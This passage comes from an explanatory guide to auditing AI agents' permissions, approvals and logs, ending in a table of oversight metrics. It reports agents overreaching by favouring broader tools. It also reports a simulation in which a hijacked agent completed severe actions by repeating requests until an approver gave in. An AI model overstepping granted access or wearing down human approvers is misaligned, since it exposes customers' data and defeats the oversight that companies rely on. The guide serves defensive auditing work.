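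These results suggest that people will accept narrower permissions if the interface makes them easy to choose. They don't show that participants approved less overreach, which was the main problem in Yan's experiment. ConLeash also uses a language model to describe each call. This took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests, and a wrong description can cause a missed or unnecessary prompt.

### Signs that an analysis is failing

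*Unused permissions.* The analyst can compare the permissions in the inventory with the calls in the log. If the agent hasn't used a permission for several months, the company should ask which task still needs it. A permission for an annual report may be legitimate, but the company can grant it when the report is due. If the agent never uses a narrow tool but often uses a broader one that does the same job, it may have the habit Yang and colleagues found.

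Companies that grant broad access at the start often plan to restrict it later, but Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says the day for locking things down "rarely comes" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in the same article, only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

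If an approver refuses nothing for a month, the agent may have made no bad requests, or the approver may have stopped reading the requests. The company can check by adding a few invented bad drafts to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from being sent. For the support agent, one draft might contain another customer's address.

Repeated attempts can get past a careful approver just as they can get past a model. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a hijacked agent with no monitor always completed a severe action by repeating its requests. Automatically refusing every request after the first in each session reduced the agent's success rate to 17.3%. The researchers assumed how quickly a reviewer tires, so these figures only illustrate the benefit of limiting requests.

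Every call in the log should match a link in the graph. If one doesn't, the analyst can't rely on a finding of "no path" until somebody has explained the call and searched the graph again. The call may come from a change that should have triggered a new inventory, or from a connection that was never in the configuration files. Majeed and colleagues found a few applications that receive an MCP server's address only at launch, so the address doesn't appear in those files.

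This comparison needs complete logs. In the survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. OpenAI's list of what a log should contain at minimum includes who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. Without the result, an investigator can't tell a blocked attempt from a completed one.

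A reviewer should ask for the counts behind each percentage, because "no successful attacks" means little if nobody made a forbidden call.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What should prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tests | Paths on which someone forced the forbidden call, out of all paths that matter | Paths where the only evidence is that the model refused |
| Completed harmful effects | Forbidden calls that took effect, out of forbidden calls made | Any completed effect, or very few calls |
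| False denials | Legitimate calls refused, out of legitimate calls made | A rising rate, or nobody checking refusals |
| Completed work | Ordinary tasks finished with the limits on and off | A large difference between the two |
| Bad requests caught | Invented bad requests refused, out of those added to the queue | Any approval of a serious one |
| Rules that decide | "Allow" and "never" rules, out of all rules | Nearly every rule says "ask" |
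| Unused permissions | Permissions with no recorded use, out of all permissions | The same ones appear at every review |
| Unexplained calls | Logged calls with no matching link, out of all logged calls | Any call that nobody can explain |
| Time to stop | Time from the order to stop until the last token and delegated task end | Nobody has measured it |
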